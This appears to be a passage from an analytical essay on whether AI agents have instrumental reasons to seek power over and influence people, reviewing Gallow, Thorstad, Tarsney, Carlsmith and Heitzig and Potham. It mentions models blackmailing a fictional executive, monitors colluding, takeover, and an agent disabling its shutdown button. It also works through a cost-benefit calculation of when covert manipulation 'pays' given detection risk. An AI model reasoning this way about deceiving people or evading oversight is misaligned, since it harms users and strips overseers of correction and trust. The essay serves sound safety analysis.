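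Still, the bank robbery example applies to small acts of influence too. An agent may care about honesty, or have a better option. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. More resources might help it in principle, but gathering them would delay the milk.

### What random goals favour

Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its goals were random, so that we had no reason to expect it to like one outcome more than another. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But when a decision involves more options or several steps, Gallow finds that the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its goals as they are, or give it more choices later.

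The first of these gives an agent at most a slight reason to make people predictable. Suppose an agent has three plans, each with two possible results. In two of the plans, the result depends on a person who is equally likely to respond either way. In the third, the agent has made one response 90% likely. If the agent's goals follow a normal distribution, Gallow's formula implies that the third plan is best 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. Pressure can also make people less predictable. Gallow notes that even a plan to eliminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded.

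The bias towards more choices gives a stronger reason to influence people, because people often control what an agent can do next. Suppose an agent could do any of ten projects with a manager's permission, but only one other project without it. If the values of all eleven are equally uncertain, an agent with random goals would prefer one of the ten in ten cases out of eleven, so it would usually want permission. This calculation leaves out what the agent would have to do to get permission.

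A bias towards keeping its goals would give an agent a reason to influence anyone who could retrain it. Philosophers dispute whether rational agents would have this bias. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Real goals are less random than Gallow assumes. In the model, how much an agent values one outcome is unrelated to how much it values a similar one. But an agent that wants confirmed meetings probably doesn't care much how they get confirmed, so it will value anything that helps across many of the possible ways of confirming them. Convergence may therefore be stronger in practice than in the model.

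### Counting outcomes

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that keeping options open tends to be optimal for most possible goals. In a simple version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time.

Thorstad objects that this depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose we replace the single shutdown outcome with nine harmless ones in "Dreamland", each a different way of counting sheep. The best outcome now lies in Dreamland three-quarters of the time. Either adding such outcomes is an easy way for designers to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all nine as roughly equivalent, in which case the number of outcomes was never a good guide to its behaviour. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady who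 wants to cross the road than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her.

How agents acquire their goals matters more. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn a good deal of ordinary morality from their training. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), objects that arguments for catastrophe often assume a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but unable to grasp the reasons against doing so. As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

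An agent's understanding of moral reasons is weak evidence of how it would act, because it can understand a reason without giving it much weight. The models that blackmailed a fictional executive, for example, could probably have explained why blackmail is wrong. Thorstad's objection is that others have assumed this indifference instead of arguing for it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence thesis against both philosophers. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. Free information always puts an agent in such a position, since the agent can ignore what it learns. This supports the claim that agents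 have reason to model people, as long as learning about them takes few resources.

Influence passes the test only if it adds options without removing any. An assistant that can ask people to read messages in the morning loses no options, because it can also choose not to ask. But an agent that deceives someone gains some options and loses others, such as being believed next time. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. An agent satisfied with nearly any outcome mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please mainly wants better odds of the few good ones.

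The thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. It is much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and takes resources. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

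### Motives, options and the size of the goal

In an essay on when AI systems would seek power against their designers' wishes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we have to look at all of a system's motives and options together. To seek power, the system must make plans, follow them consistently and consider a plan that involves seeking power. It must also care about outcomes over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be, but it has time to send a colleague a misleading message. Influencing one person can therefore be useful over a much shorter period than large-scale power-seeking.

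For an agent to seek power, doing so must also be its best choice overall. Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how satisfied she is with her job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Any of the last three could be enough to stop her. Designers can work on both an agent's motives and its options, much as societies prevent crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

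These restraints weaken when success is easy. A system that could take over the world in many ways would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a way that avoided whatever it most disliked doing. Even a small benefit might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI advances very fast, but not inevitable, since slightly weaker systems could help keep a stronger one in check. A persuasive agent talking to one trusting person may be in a similar position, with many ways to change that person's mind and little risk in trying any of them.

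The size of an agent's goal limits how much influence is useful to it. An assistant that has to arrange one meeting needs one person's attention for a few minutes, and influence over a city would be useless to it. An agent that runs a company for five years could benefit from influencing customers, regulators and rivals. Training an agent on small tasks doesn't guarantee that its goals will stay small, just as humans evolved in small groups but some now try to change the world.

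### The cost of influence in the meeting example

In the version of the meeting example where evening readers respond less, an assistant that adapts to people's habits gets 70% of meetings confirmed. If it also persuades people to read messages in the morning, it gets 78%, so influence adds an average of 0.08 confirmed meetings for each one it tries to schedule. Suppose the assistant's objective counts the nuisance of asking someone to change as a one-time loss of half a meeting. The total gain is 0.48 after six meetings and 0.56 after seven, so it first exceeds the loss at the seventh meeting.

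Now suppose that the assistant changes the habit covertly, with a 5% risk that the person finds out. That person and their colleagues would then stop trusting it, at a cost of 20 confirmed meetings. The expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 meeting, which brings the total cost to 1.5, so covert influence pays only from the nineteenth meeting. In general, influence pays if

*N* × *g* > *c* + *r* × *L*

where *N* is the number of meetings, *g* the gain from each, *c* the one-off cost, *r* the risk of discovery and *L* the loss if it happens.

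| Situation | Influence pays from meeting |
|---|---|
| Open request | 7 |
| Covert, 1% risk of discovery | 9 |
| Covert, 5% risk | 19 |
| Covert, 20% risk | 57 |
| Covert, 5% risk, but the assistant doesn't know people's habits | 10 |
| Covert, 5% risk, and the assistant counts deceit as a loss of five meetings | 82 |

The last row shows that an aversion to deceit can delay manipulation but doesn't rule it out, because the gains from enough meetings will outweigh any fixed aversion. A strict rule against deceit would hold however many meetings there were.

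More meetings don't help if the assistant risks discovery at every one. Each meeting brings a gain of 0.08 and an expected loss of 20 times the risk, so covert influence is never worthwhile if the risk is above 0.4% per meeting. Using the same trick on many people is also dangerous. If each has a 5% chance of noticing, at least one of 14 people probably will. A widely used assistant could lose the trust of everyone else after one public complaint.

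A downside deters an agent only if it affects the agent's objective. If an assistant is scored only on the confirmations it gets this month, annoying people or losing their trust next month doesn't lower its score. An act could therefore raise the assistant's score while harming the company that owns it.

Planning further ahead can weaken an agent's reason to influence people. In the earlier example, an assistant that breaks its promise not to send reminders gains 0.15 once, but loses 0.05 at every later meeting if people come to expect reminders. It ends up worse off if it meets those people more than three more times. Agents that plan far ahead have more reason to seek influence that brings lasting benefits for a one-time loss, and less reason to seek a quick gain that damages their reputation.

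### Asking, adapting and bargaining

The figure of nineteen meetings comes from comparing covert influence with leaving people's habits alone, but the assistant could also ask people to switch. Asking already gets 90% of them to do so, so a covert method that did no better would only add risk. Even a covert method that worked on everyone would raise the success rate only from 0.78 to 0.80. It would take 51 meetings for the gains to outweigh the expected loss of one meeting.

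Adapting may make even asking unnecessary, as it does when morning and evening readers are equally responsive.

If people would rather not change, the assistant may be able to bargain. Suppose each switch to mornings is as bad for the recipient as losing 0.03 meetings. The assistant gains 0.08, so it could offer something worth 0.05, such as first choice of meeting times, and both would be better off. If each switch is as bad as losing 0.10 meetings, the assistant cannot fully compensate the recipient and still benefit. Only pressure or deception would then work, and the recipient would lose more than the assistant gained.

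An agent can also follow shared norms and keep its own routine, such as always writing at nine o'clock. That way it misleads nobody and has no secret to protect.

Given these alternatives, most of the influence that a rational agent has reason to exert will be ordinary. The alternatives fail when the agent has nothing acceptable to offer people who would refuse if they understood what it wanted. The agent must then choose between manipulation and failure. The volunteer who rejected an AI agent's code put that agent in roughly this position, and many laboratory tests deliberately create the same situation.

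### How much manipulation achieves

The gain of 0.08 is invented. Studies with real people suggest that the gain from manipulation varies a lot. In the experiments on companion apps, the most effective emotional appeals greatly increased engagement after users said goodbye, but some tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app.

In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, models that used manipulative cues more often did not consistently influence people more. An agent that manipulated people could therefore risk discovery and gain little more than it would from an honest request.

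A single well-chosen lie, such as the invented quotes in the business simulations, might still work well. These studies also measure how people respond to manipulation, not whether an agent with some other task would choose to manipulate anyone.

### Law, reputation and oversight

Law and reputation often make manipulation a poor strategy for people, and some participants in the AI safety debate expect both to restrain AI agents too. On this view, people avoid fraud more because societies have learned to punish it than because of inborn scruples, and rational agents facing similar penalties would avoid it too. When a kind of cheating works, it spreads until the rules change. For example, students began handing in work written by ChatGPT because it worked, and schools may respond with supervised exams.

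Others reply that penalties work only because most people care about norms for their own sake. Honest people staff the courts and the police, and some will report a fraud even when doing so harms them. Most people never look seriously for crimes they could get away with. An agent that didn't care about norms might look much harder and find more opportunities. Enforcement would be harder still if the enforcers were AI agents that cared only about their own goals.

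Both sides can agree that penalties are less effective when manipulation is harder to detect, and it will be harder to detect if agents' abilities outgrow their overseers'. In the example, if the risk of discovery falls from 5% to 1%, covert influence is worthwhile from the ninth meeting instead of the nineteenth. To keep the expected loss the same, the penalty would have to rise from 20 meetings to 100. Overseers can also use other AI systems to watch the agent, but Carlsmith warns that those systems might cooperate with it or pursue goals of their own.

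Greater ability can also reduce an agent's need for people. An agent that can earn its own money and run its own computers has less reason to influence the people who used to provide them, but also less reason to keep their trust. The reason to manipulate people may therefore be strongest at intermediate levels of ability, when people still control things the agent needs but can no longer tell what it is doing.

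### Rewarding agents for preserving people's options

Instead of making influence costly, designers could give an agent the goal of keeping people's options open. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they do have. With the paper's suggested settings, a person's power in bits is

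*W* = log₂ Σ V(*g*)²

where V(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it, and the sum covers all their possible goals. Someone who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit of power. If they succeed only 90% of the time, they have log₂(2 × 0.81), or about 0.70 bits.

The agent's score depends on the sum of −2^(−*W*) over everyone, to discourage it from giving most of the power to a few people. Taking away a person's last choice between two options lowers this sum by 0.5. Giving more power to someone who already has such a choice raises it by less than 0.5, so such a gain can't make up for another person's loss of their last choice.

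Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a human's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move aside, although it did not know where the human wanted to go. Their analysis of other simple situations suggests that such an agent would follow social norms, commit in advance to how it will respond to instructions, and sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example with a 10% human error rate, it asks twice.

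This objective doesn't score the agent on what people actually want, so it removes the reason to make them easier to please but also leaves their preferences unprotected. If the scheduling assistant leads people to prefer mornings but they can still read messages in the evening, their measured power stays the same. The agent may even have a new reason to make people predictable to one another, since people can achieve more goals when others behave as they expect.

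The objective also does not rule out deception. Heitzig and Potham find that the agent might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals. To discourage this, they suggest penalising any gap between how people expect others to behave and how the agent predicts those others will behave. That penalty would not cover lies about anything else. They also find that the agent might disable a button that would destroy it, because it could then no longer help anyone.
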